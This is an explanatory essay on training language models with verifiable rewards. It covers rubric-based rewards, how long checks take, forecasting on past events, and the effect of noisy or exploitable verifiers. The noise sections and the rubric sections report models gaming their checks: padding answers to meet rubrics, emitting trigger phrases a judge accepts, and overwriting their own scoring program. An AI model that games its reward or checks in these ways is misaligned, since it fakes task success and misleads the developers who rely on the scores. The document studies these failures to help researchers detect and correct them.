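### Splitting quality into requirements

When a customer's experts disagree about the right answer, OpenAI advises the customer to rewrite the prompt, add context or split the task into clearer parts until the experts agree. A rubric similarly splits the grading into separate criteria. Two doctors may disagree about which of two replies to a patient is better, yet agree on whether each reply mentions the maximum dose.

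Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, working from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the attempts. In one variant, the judge decides separately whether the attempt meets each requirement, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the requirements met / total weight of all requirements

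With a single requirement, "matches the answer key", this is ordinary RLVR. One of the study's examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood during the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table uses the study's weights to score two invented answers. The short one says only "about 150 mEq over four hours". The long one goes through the patient's data, applies the formula and recommends all 780.

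| Requirement | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains that the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
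| Warns against correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | No |
| **Reward** | 5.3 | 1.0 / 5.3 = 0.19 | 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 |

The dangerous answer gets the higher total, even if every doctor would accept the judge's verdict on each item. A complete and correct answer would score higher than both, so training doesn't necessarily lead to the dangerous one. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from another variant, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This allows the judge to mark down an answer for one fatal mistake.

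They tested the approach on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors wrote the rubrics. The scores below are for 1,000 conversations kept out of training.

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
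| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as a reference answer without a rubric, and combining them worked better than either alone. Splitting quality into requirements therefore seems to add something beyond the expert's answer. However, the test favours models trained on rubrics, because HealthBench also scores answers by rubric and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

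The strongest result on professional work comes from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the open model Kimi-K2.7 on 1,465 tasks from ten fields, including law, insurance and construction. Each task came with a real document, typically 27 pages long, and an expert's rubric of about 11 requirements. Some rubric items penalized likely mistakes that the question didn't mention.

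In the first of three training rounds, the model learned, without rewards, to produce the answer it would have written after reading feedback on an earlier attempt. The second and third rounds used reinforcement learning with the rubrics. On 100 new tasks of the same type, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 11.0% to 13.0% after the first round and to 24.5% after the second, so most of the gain came with the rubric rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% on the public leaderboard.

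Mehta and colleagues got less clear results on a different kind of work, the 220 professional tasks in GDPval, which require tools and finished files. The average score rose from 0.571 to 0.742 after the first round, fell to 0.703 after the second and ended at 0.746, so the rubric rewards added almost nothing to the final average. The team also set aside two of the final model's three test runs because about 40% of the attempts in them had stopped after a single message. The model that judged these tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini, had also supplied the rewards in training.

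### Do rubrics train what is easy to list?

A rubric writer can easily list facts a good answer should mention, but it is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. A model trained on rubrics might therefore learn to mention more and more facts while its answers get worse.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubric rewards and had three leading models compare its medical answers before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

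Errors by the grader that supplies the reward can also produce such a gap, but these figures come from a run with a strong grader, and the rubrics may be another cause. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and 8.6% to whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable. Even in HealthBench, where doctors wrote the items, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. The researchers didn't change this balance and train again, so they haven't shown that it caused the decline. They also ran each training set-up only once, and all the judges were language models.

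*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern averaged over three training runs. After rubric training, scores rose on requirements about coverage and fell on doctors' requirements that the training hadn't used. Without seeing a rubric, judges from one model family preferred the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of the pairs, and judges from another preferred it in nearly all of them. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and still failed both doctors' requirements.

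Adding negative items is an obvious remedy, but useful ones may be hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the items about pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that the model writing the rubrics couldn't anticipate which mistakes mattered. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality decline as the total score rises, especially those with few or no items. They compared attempts separately on each aspect and used an overall preference judgement to capture what the rubric had missed, and they report better answers in chat, science and medicine. But this brings back the overall judgement that rubrics were meant to replace.

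Other experiments show that rubric training doesn't have to produce padding. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small model trained on prompts with several explicit instructions each. Its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became 33% shorter. The test had only 81 prompts, and the researchers had also used them to choose the best version of the model. In the Surge AI study, answers stayed at about 9,700 tokens while the share that met every requirement more than doubled.

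Models trained on rubrics have also improved on tests that don't use rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' model did up to 7% better, in relative terms, on difficult multiple-choice science questions than a model trained on a judge's overall rating. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on rubrics for research tasks improved results on expert reasoning tests. Padding an answer with relevant facts wouldn't help much on a multiple-choice test, so these models probably learned something more useful than padding.

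Rubric quality also matters. *Rubricon* (2026) compares two ways of generating rubrics for the same health questions, with everything else unchanged. The better rubrics raised the trained model's score on doctors' rubrics for new questions by 0.0315, a small but statistically clear gain. Because both training and testing used rubrics, this result can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't cover.

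The conflicting results may reflect differences between the tasks. If a user gives seven instructions, a list of seven requirements covers most of what the user wants. In the document tasks, the source largely determines what is correct. A worried parent also needs a short answer with the important part first, and the rubrics apparently didn't capture that. For creative writing, a list of requirements probably captures even less. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a system that scores a text on several dimensions and divides the points earned by the points available. If the scoring fails, the system uses 0.4, so it always produces a number. A developer can't tell from that number alone whether readers would agree with it.

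### What remains of the criterion

Training can work without everyone agreeing. DeepSeek relied on agreement among mathematicians, and the exam questions only required an expert to have written down an answer. A workable version of Wei's criterion is that competent judges would mostly prefer the same attempts, and that somebody has turned their judgement into a check that works on new attempts. The ulcer question would still meet this criterion, so a developer who wants true answers needs some evidence for the answer key besides experts' acceptance of it.

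A rubric can provide the check, but its total score may not match the judges' view of the whole answer. Developers can test this by showing judges answers from before and after training, without the rubric. Judges might disagree with each other about poems, but they mostly agreed with each other about Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers and disagreed with the rubric.

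## Fast and scalable checking: how long one check takes and how many can run at once

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists speed (a check takes a few seconds) and scale (many checks can run at once) as separate properties. A verifier whose scores every judge accepts can still be impractical if each score takes too long or too few people can do the scoring.

Checking quickly and running many checks at once don't make up for each other. An expert who checks quickly still can't score a thousand attempts at once. A laboratory can test a thousand water samples for bacteria overnight, but more equipment won't make the bacteria grow in a few seconds.

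### An illustrative training run

Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, each based on 64 problems with 16 attempts per problem. Each update needs 64 × 16 = 1,024 checks, so the whole run needs 1,024,000. If the model waits for every score before it updates, the checks take

total time = number of updates × rounds per update × time per check

Each update requires scoring 1,024 attempts. If 1,024 checks can run at once, this takes one round of simultaneous checks. With ten graders, it takes 103 rounds.

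| Time per check | 1,024 at once | 10 at once |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| Ten minutes | 6.9 days | 715 days |
| One day | 1,000 days | 282 years |

Ten people would finish in 715 days, almost two years, only if they graded day and night. With eight-hour shifts and 250 working days a year, they would need more than eight years. Hiring more graders would help, but only up to 1,024 of them, because each update has to finish before the model makes the attempts for the next. If each check took a day, the checks would still take 1,000 days even with a million laboratories.

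The developer could make fewer, larger updates. Ten updates of 102,400 attempts each would use the same number of checks and take ten days. But all attempts in an update come from the same version of the model, so the model gets only nine chances to build on what it has learned.

### Training while the checks run

The calculation assumes that everything else stops during checking. *Asynchronous* training avoids this. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), which presents a set of visual reasoning tasks, describes a cautious version in which separate machines check one batch of attempts while the main processors generate the next. The model then learns from attempts that are at most one round out of date. Checking adds no waiting time only if checking a batch takes no longer than generating one.

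A developer can keep training during long checks by using attempts from earlier versions of the model. With a one-day check and an update every 14.4 minutes, 1,000 updates would take about eleven days, including a day's wait for the first results. Each update would use attempts from a version of the model 100 updates old, and the developer would need to be able to run 102,400 checks at once.

Old attempts are also less useful because they contain mistakes the model may no longer make. And because training limits how far a token's probability can move, a correct attempt can't further raise the probability of a token that has become more than 20% more probable since the model wrote it.

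Learning from stored data goes further still, because the developer collects all the attempts, waits once for the results and then trains on them. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that wrote several forecasts for each question from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers ranked pairs of forecasts by how close they came to the outcome, so that 5% ranked above 10% if the event didn't happen, and trained the model on the ranked pairs. With this method, the model doesn't learn from new attempts as it improves. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that was a disadvantage mainly later in training.

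### Where checking holds up training

A slow check matters less when the attempts themselves take a long time. *Dockerless* (2026) measures this for models that fix software. Over 7,680 attempts, an attempt took 2,308 seconds (about 38 minutes) on average, and checking added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the verifier. The slowest verifier, a model that explored the code instead of running tests, took far longer than Wei's few seconds but accounted for only 7.2% of the total time.

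In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) report the opposite problem with formal proofs. Their model produced each proof step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for the proof checker. The checker ran on ordinary processors, and use of the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that ran the model stayed below 10%. Li and Shi say the problem depends on the workload and recommend running many checkers for each GPU. Their set-up was small, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction.

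The proof checker delayed training even though it meets Wei's standard for speed, while the software verifier caused little delay despite failing that standard. The ratio of checking time to attempt time is therefore a better guide than a fixed number of seconds to whether checking will delay training.

Language-model judges often fall between these cases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that each training step took 79.9% longer with a model judge than with a rule-based check, or 43.5% longer when the judge ran alongside the generation of attempts. In *VBVR-Pro*, 2,200 steps on 128 GPUs took 5.1 days with a rule-based scorer and 8.3 days with a model judge.

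Overlapping the work can even slow training down. *StageBreaker* (2026) describes training for video generation in which some GPUs only scored outputs. Those GPUs sat idle while the model updated, and the remaining GPUs had more work. Training became 20–29% slower than when the same GPUs did both jobs. *RollPacker* (2025) adds that checking takes a larger share of the time once engineers have made the attempts faster. Checking code is often slow because a faulty program may run until it reaches the time limit.

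Better design can remove much of this delay. *AlphaGRPO* (2026), a paper on image generation, breaks the judgement of each picture into questions that the judge answers with a single yes or no. One GPU could handle more than 500 such requests at a time. Engineering and more hardware can usually shorten checks that take seconds or minutes, but developers can't do much about a check that has to wait for something to happen in the world.

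### Attempts that cannot start again

A task can be quick to check without being "efficient" or "resettable" in Karpathy's sense. For example, when a model negotiates the sale of a used bicycle, reading the agreed price takes a second, but the model can make a first offer to each buyer only once.

This is a problem for GRPO in particular, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose one buyer would pay up to $100 and another up to $60, and the model sells to the first for $70 and to the second for $58. If the training program compares the two prices, it rewards the first negotiation, although the model could have gotten $30 more there and only $2 more in the second. Comparing sixteen attempts with the same buyer would avoid this error. Without resets, the developer has to average over many buyers or train another network to estimate what each would pay, and both require many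 more negotiations.

Li and Shi are concerned about this problem for agents that phone a bank on a customer's behalf. Every call is real, so wasting a group in which all the calls fail is expensive. In their tests on computer file tasks, DAPO, which replaces such groups by sampling again, generated 5.6 times as many attempts as it used. On a computer this only takes extra processing time, but with real calls it would mean phoning the bank five or six times for each call the model learned from.

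A forecast is the opposite case. A model can forecast the same election sixteen times because its forecasts don't affect the result, but nobody can check them until the votes are counted.

### Training on events that have already happened

As with the question of whether a company will survive, developers can avoid that wait by using past events that the model hasn't read about. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model and 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, later adding 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was

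reward = −(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average squared error is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Standard GRPO made the model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model's two attempts forecast 2% and 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the 2% forecast has the lower squared error, by 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096. If it does, the 10% forecast has the lower squared error, by 0.9604 − 0.81 = 0.1504. Over many such events the 10% forecast does better, since 0.1 × 0.1504 = 0.0150 is more than 0.9 × 0.0096 = 0.0086. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The 2% forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time, so training favours it.

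With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. The best version used another algorithm that also avoids the division, and it combined seven forecasts per question. On 1,265 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices did much better, at 0.151.

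Turtel and colleagues used each question about a past event only once, because on a second pass the model learned the outcomes. This limits the supply of questions, so later projects generate them from the news instead of relying on prediction markets, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 past events. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

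Some of these results come from companies that sell forecasts or training data. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how one of them, the forecasting company Mantic, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally ahead of the best general models in the comparison, on a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight. Without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

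In all these projects, the evidence was gathered before training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for itself while training on just over 2,100 questions, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff date. On 265 questions, the trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. If they calculated the score as Turtel and colleagues did, always answering 50% would have beaten both models.

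In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real events, waiting a day to check each forecast. Every evening for eight days, three small models searched the web and made four forecasts for each of 500 questions about the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The system stored the forecasts, looked up the outcomes the following evening and then updated the models. Accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) generally improved from day to day. The advantage of waiting is that the models can't find the answer by searching, because it doesn't exist yet when they make their forecasts.

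Even here, the system couldn't find an outcome in time for 35.65% of the questions and discarded them. That leaves about 1,290 scored attempts per model per day, or roughly 10,000 in eight days. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 500 times that eight-day total. Its 10,400 training steps would have taken 28 years at one step a day.

Forecasts can be checked against past events because the model only has to predict what happened. In most other slow tasks, the model's action affects the outcome. Sales records show what a buyer did after one offer, but not what the buyer would have done after a different one, and no archive contains the health effects of a diet nobody has followed.

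### Simulators and automated laboratories

A simulator runs quickly, can start over, and can respond to actions that nobody has taken before. Han and colleagues mention several built for web and office tasks, including WebArena, which recreates working websites, and AppWorld, which fills a set of apps with fictitious users. What a model learns in a simulator may not work on real websites and apps.

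Li and Shi used isolated computer environments to teach a model not to run destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Learning this on real databases would have been expensive. Penalizing these commands during training reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model succeeded at around 10% of its tasks with or without the penalty. Li and Shi expect the method, but not the numbers, to carry over to live phone calls, where they haven't tested it.

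Automated laboratories mainly increase how many checks can run at once. A standard plate has 96 small wells, so eleven plates can hold the 1,024 attempts for one update, and a robot can fill them overnight. But if the cells in the wells need a day to respond, the illustrative run still takes 1,000 days. Automation shortens a check only when the delay came from people handling the samples.

### Feedback that comes only from deployment

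If records, simulators and laboratories all fall short, a model may have to learn a task by doing it for real customers. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated how much this will slow AI down. Narayanan, a computer scientist, argued that models will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside real organizations. A company that sells a travel-booking agent, for example, has to wait for it to fail, and customers may not want to be the ones affected. He added that expensive errors are a separate obstacle, because a user can ignore a bad research summary but loses money on a bad purchase.

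Tom Reed takes this further. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI companies could automate their own research and still not get superhuman systems in most other fields. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- AI gets good at what it can practise, and for most tasks the written record contains descriptions and advice, but not the work itself. There is plenty of public code, but no comparable record of people raising money from investors.
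- Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if there is no relevant data.
- Simulations don't help either, because the developers can't tell whether a model is getting better at something they can't observe. Some of the information, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until people make their choices.

He concludes that to get the data, companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy or recreate parts of the economy themselves.

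The point about preferences is the strongest, because even with a perfect record of past sales, a company may not be able to predict how people will react to a new product. But Reed's claim about missing data is too broad. The forecasting models learned from real elections and markets without having to be deployed first. Hospitals, courts and companies hold other records that AI developers don't have, but these records already exist, so the problem is getting access to them.

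Deployment also increases the number of tasks a developer can observe at once more than it shortens the wait for each result. A company with a million users can observe a million negotiations in parallel, but a house sale still takes months. Even with full access to the economy, a developer would get few rounds of feedback on slow tasks.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, replied to Narayanan that models might learn most of what they need from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to get, and apply it to tasks where data is harder to get. They might also become better at learning. In the illustrative run, needing ten updates instead of 1,000 would cut the total wait for one-day checks from 1,000 days to ten.

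Reed doubts this. He says that at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single weakness in a leading model. He suggests that AI companies wouldn't need this piecemeal work if skills carried over easily. But even if skills transfer substantially, companies might pay for targeted training because it is quicker than hoping for transfer. Reed admits he may be underestimating how well this kind of training generalizes. He also argues that researchers need a wide range of real problems to tell which of two learning methods is better. That would make a fast learner harder to develop, but not impossible.

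Narayanan agreed with Cotra that large gains on open-ended tasks from training on games, or truly convincing simulations, would be strong evidence against a speed limit. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would also convince him, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra pointed out that outsiders have trouble measuring this transfer because they don't know what the companies trained their models on.

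## Low noise: random errors and errors a model can exploit

Wei's fourth property, low noise, requires the result of a check to reflect the quality of the solution. A verifier that is fast and can check thousands of attempts at once can still make two kinds of error. Its false-positive rate, ρ0, is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, and its false-negative rate, ρ1, is the share of correct attempts that it rejects.

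*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A language model acting as judge accepted a solution whose final answer was a row of empty boxes. A rule-based checker rejected the answer 0.028672 because the answer key gave it as the fraction 448/15625.

### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose the errors are random, so that nothing about an attempt affects the chance of an error except whether the attempt is correct. With a pass rate of p, a share p of the attempts is correct and earns the reward 1 − ρ1 of the time. The remaining 1 − p are wrong and earn it ρ0 of the time. On average the model therefore earns

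expected reward = p(1 − ρ1) + (1 − p)ρ0 = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)p

If ρ0 is 0.1 and ρ1 is 0.3, a correct attempt earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.6, but the correct attempt still earns more on average.

The same thing happens to the advantages in GRPO. In a large group with a quarter of the attempts correct, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25, which happens to be the same as with a perfect verifier. An accepted attempt therefore still gets an advantage of +1.73 and a rejected one −0.58. But a correct attempt is accepted only 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 × 1.73 − 0.3 × 0.58 = +1.04. A wrong attempt's average is 0.1 × 1.73 − 0.9 × 0.58 = −0.35. Both averages are 60% of what a perfect verifier would give.

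These are averages, and on hard problems they become apparent only over many attempts. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts contain 100 correct ones. The verifier accepts 70 of those and 990 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so 93% of the rewards go to wrong attempts. A correct attempt is still seven times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

Random errors also affect groups in which all eight attempts are wrong, which would otherwise contribute nothing to training. With ρ0 at 0.1, at least one of the eight gets a reward in 57% of such groups, and training then makes an arbitrary wrong attempt more probable. Over many groups these changes tend to cancel, but they add random movement to the weights.

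*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of GRPO around the factor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, which statisticians call Youden's index. In this theory, if the index is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks and the model eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect verifier. Noise only delays this. If the index is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers are more likely to earn a reward than correct ones, and the model gets worse.

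The delay can be long when the errors are false negatives. Late in training, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, doubling the number of updates cuts the share of wrong answers to about a quarter of its previous value. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, doubling cuts the share only to about half. By then nearly all attempts are correct, so most of those the verifier rejects are correct too.

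### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative. But because a training run has a fixed length, slower learning means lower final accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists the results at an index of 0.3. The model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without noise.

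Other experiments found that noisy rewards did surprisingly little damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.85% without noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak unit-test score of 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. Those scores are somewhat flattering, because each is the highest point of a run and nearly every one is based on a single run.

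Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. The index for those rewards was 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4, and at that value the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

If a developer knows both error rates, the formula can be reversed. Cai and colleagues replace each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

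With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.17. Correct attempts then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The normalization in ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction, so Cai and colleagues apply it after that step.

The second correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ1. It gives an accepted attempt a weight of ρ1 and a rejected one ρ1 − 1, or +0.3 and −0.7 in the example. Correct attempts then average zero and wrong ones −0.6, so training works by making wrong answers less probable. In tests with ρ0 at 0.1 and ρ1 at 0.2, both corrections brought small models close to the performance they reached with clean rewards.

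Without a correction, the same noise did more harm than the theory suggests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on a test of grade-school science fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on mathematics with this noise, but stayed at 73.9% after training without it.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the format of the model's answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but it rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, such as decimals. Training with this verifier lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. Random errors of this size should only have slowed learning, because Youden's index was positive for both groups of formats (0.75 and 0.35). With the second correction, training raised the score to 31.9%.

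### A trick that always passes

Errors that depend on what the model writes are dangerous because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Suppose the verifier still has error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, except that it accepts every attempt containing a certain phrase. At the start, only 10 of 1,000 attempts contain the phrase, and all 10 are wrong.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Average reward | Average advantage |
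|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 0.7 | +1.01 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 740 | 0.1 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 10 | 1.0 | +1.69 |

With the trick, the verifier accepts 84 of the 750 wrong attempts, or 11.2% instead of 10%, a difference that a developer auditing a sample would probably miss. But using the phrase brings more reward than answering correctly, so the phrase's probability grows fastest.

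Later in training, ordinary wrong answers may have disappeared, so that half of the attempts are correct and half are wrong but contain the phrase. The average reward is then 0.85. A correct attempt earns only 0.7, which is below average, so training now makes correct answers less probable. The false-positive rate has reached 100%, because every remaining wrong answer contains the phrase and passes. The verifier that led to this reward hacking was nearly as accurate at the start as the one with purely random errors.

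False negatives make the trick more attractive. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, a correct answer would also earn 1.0, and the phrase would have an advantage only on problems the model can't solve.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests such triggers on arithmetic tasks with known answers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly" as an opening word. A trigger that worked only half of the time had little effect, because its reward was too small compared with the reward for answering correctly. The damage depended on how much the trigger added to the reward and how often the model produced it before training.

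The same study also tested a verifier that accepted numbers close to the right answer, with no trigger word needed. One version accepted numbers on both sides of the answer, and the other on one side only. Both drove the false-positive rate close to 100%, but the one-sided version did more harm. If the answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 95 to 105, aiming for 100 is still the safest choice. If it accepts only 100 to 105, a model that isn't sure of the exact answer does better by aiming a little high.

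Models also exploit scoring errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept any answer that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. When the model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that scored it, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

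Some verifier faults stay harmless because the model never learns to exploit them. In one case in the survey, tests for simple Python problems missed many bugs, yet the amount of wrong code that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model is able to produce it, so a more capable model may exploit a verifier that was adequate for a weaker one.

A developer can't reliably tell from the rewards whether a verifier's errors are random or exploitable. A correct answer and a successful trick both earn a 1, so the average reward can rise whichever is spreading. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They add audits by a more trustworthy source. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and made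 correct answers more common, even when they audited only some attempts.

### Lucky guesses

OpenAI advises making tasks guess-proof. Even with a perfect answer key, a lucky guess will pass, and this is a false positive if the developer wants sound reasoning.

Suppose a model can work out a four-option question in 10% of its attempts and otherwise guesses at random. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are rewarded for correct reasoning and 225 of the other 900 are rewarded by luck, so guesses make up 69% of the rewarded attempts. With ten options, 90 guesses succeed and their share drops to 47%. If the question is open-ended and a guess has a 1% chance of being right, nine guesses succeed and their share is 8%.

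As long as the model guesses blindly, the errors are random. Reasoning earns a reward of 1 and guessing earns 0.25 on average, so training favours reasoning, although many updates reward lucky guesses. If the model can't work out a multiple-choice question, guessing still produces a mixture of rewards in about 90% of groups of eight. The software would discard an open-ended question that the model always fails, but it would usually keep this one because the rewards are mixed.

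A model can exploit a pattern in the answer key. Suppose the right option is C for 40% of the questions, and the model answers 35% of hard questions correctly when it reasons through them. Always choosing C on hard questions then earns more reward than trying to answer them.

### Checks that can refute but not certify

Many checks are reliable only when they reject something. A program that fails a valid test contains a bug, but one that passes every test may still have bugs the tests don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for several verifiers in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, using answers from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B before any training.

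| Tasks | Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the check catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and rule checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
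| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The public tests for TACO and LiveCodeBench have similar false-positive rates, 12.1% and 10.8%. But almost two thirds of the accepted programs on TACO are wrong, compared with a quarter on LiveCodeBench, because TACO's problems are harder. The figures imply that only about 6% of the TACO attempts were correct, against roughly 25% for LiveCodeBench.

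Xu and colleagues therefore train only on rejected attempts, making them less probable without directly reinforcing accepted ones. Their method scales this penalty by the share of the group that the check accepted. If the check accepts two of eight attempts, the method penalizes the other six at a quarter of full strength. If the check rejects all eight, the method makes no update, because the model would only learn what to avoid, without learning what to do instead.

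The comparison used the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over the five sets of tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.85% before training, 48.93% after GRPO and 52.86% after training on rejections alone. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-8B were 44.94%, 48.27% and 52.13%. This measure favors models that try varied approaches, so the results are weaker evidence of how good a single attempt is.

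GRPO improved Qwen3-4B on TACO from 13.62% to 15.89%, even though most of the programs it could reward at the start were wrong. The noise formula can explain this improvement, because the tests accepted every correct program and only 12.1% of the wrong ones, so correct programs received much higher rewards on average.

### How noisy the usual checks are

Errors are common in mathematical answer keys and test suites, despite their reputation for being clean, and they tend to go in opposite directions. According to Gupta and Joshi, rules that compare a final answer with a key almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but they reject 7–14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. When auditors rewrote a set of correct answers in another form, four configurations of widely used checkers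 accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

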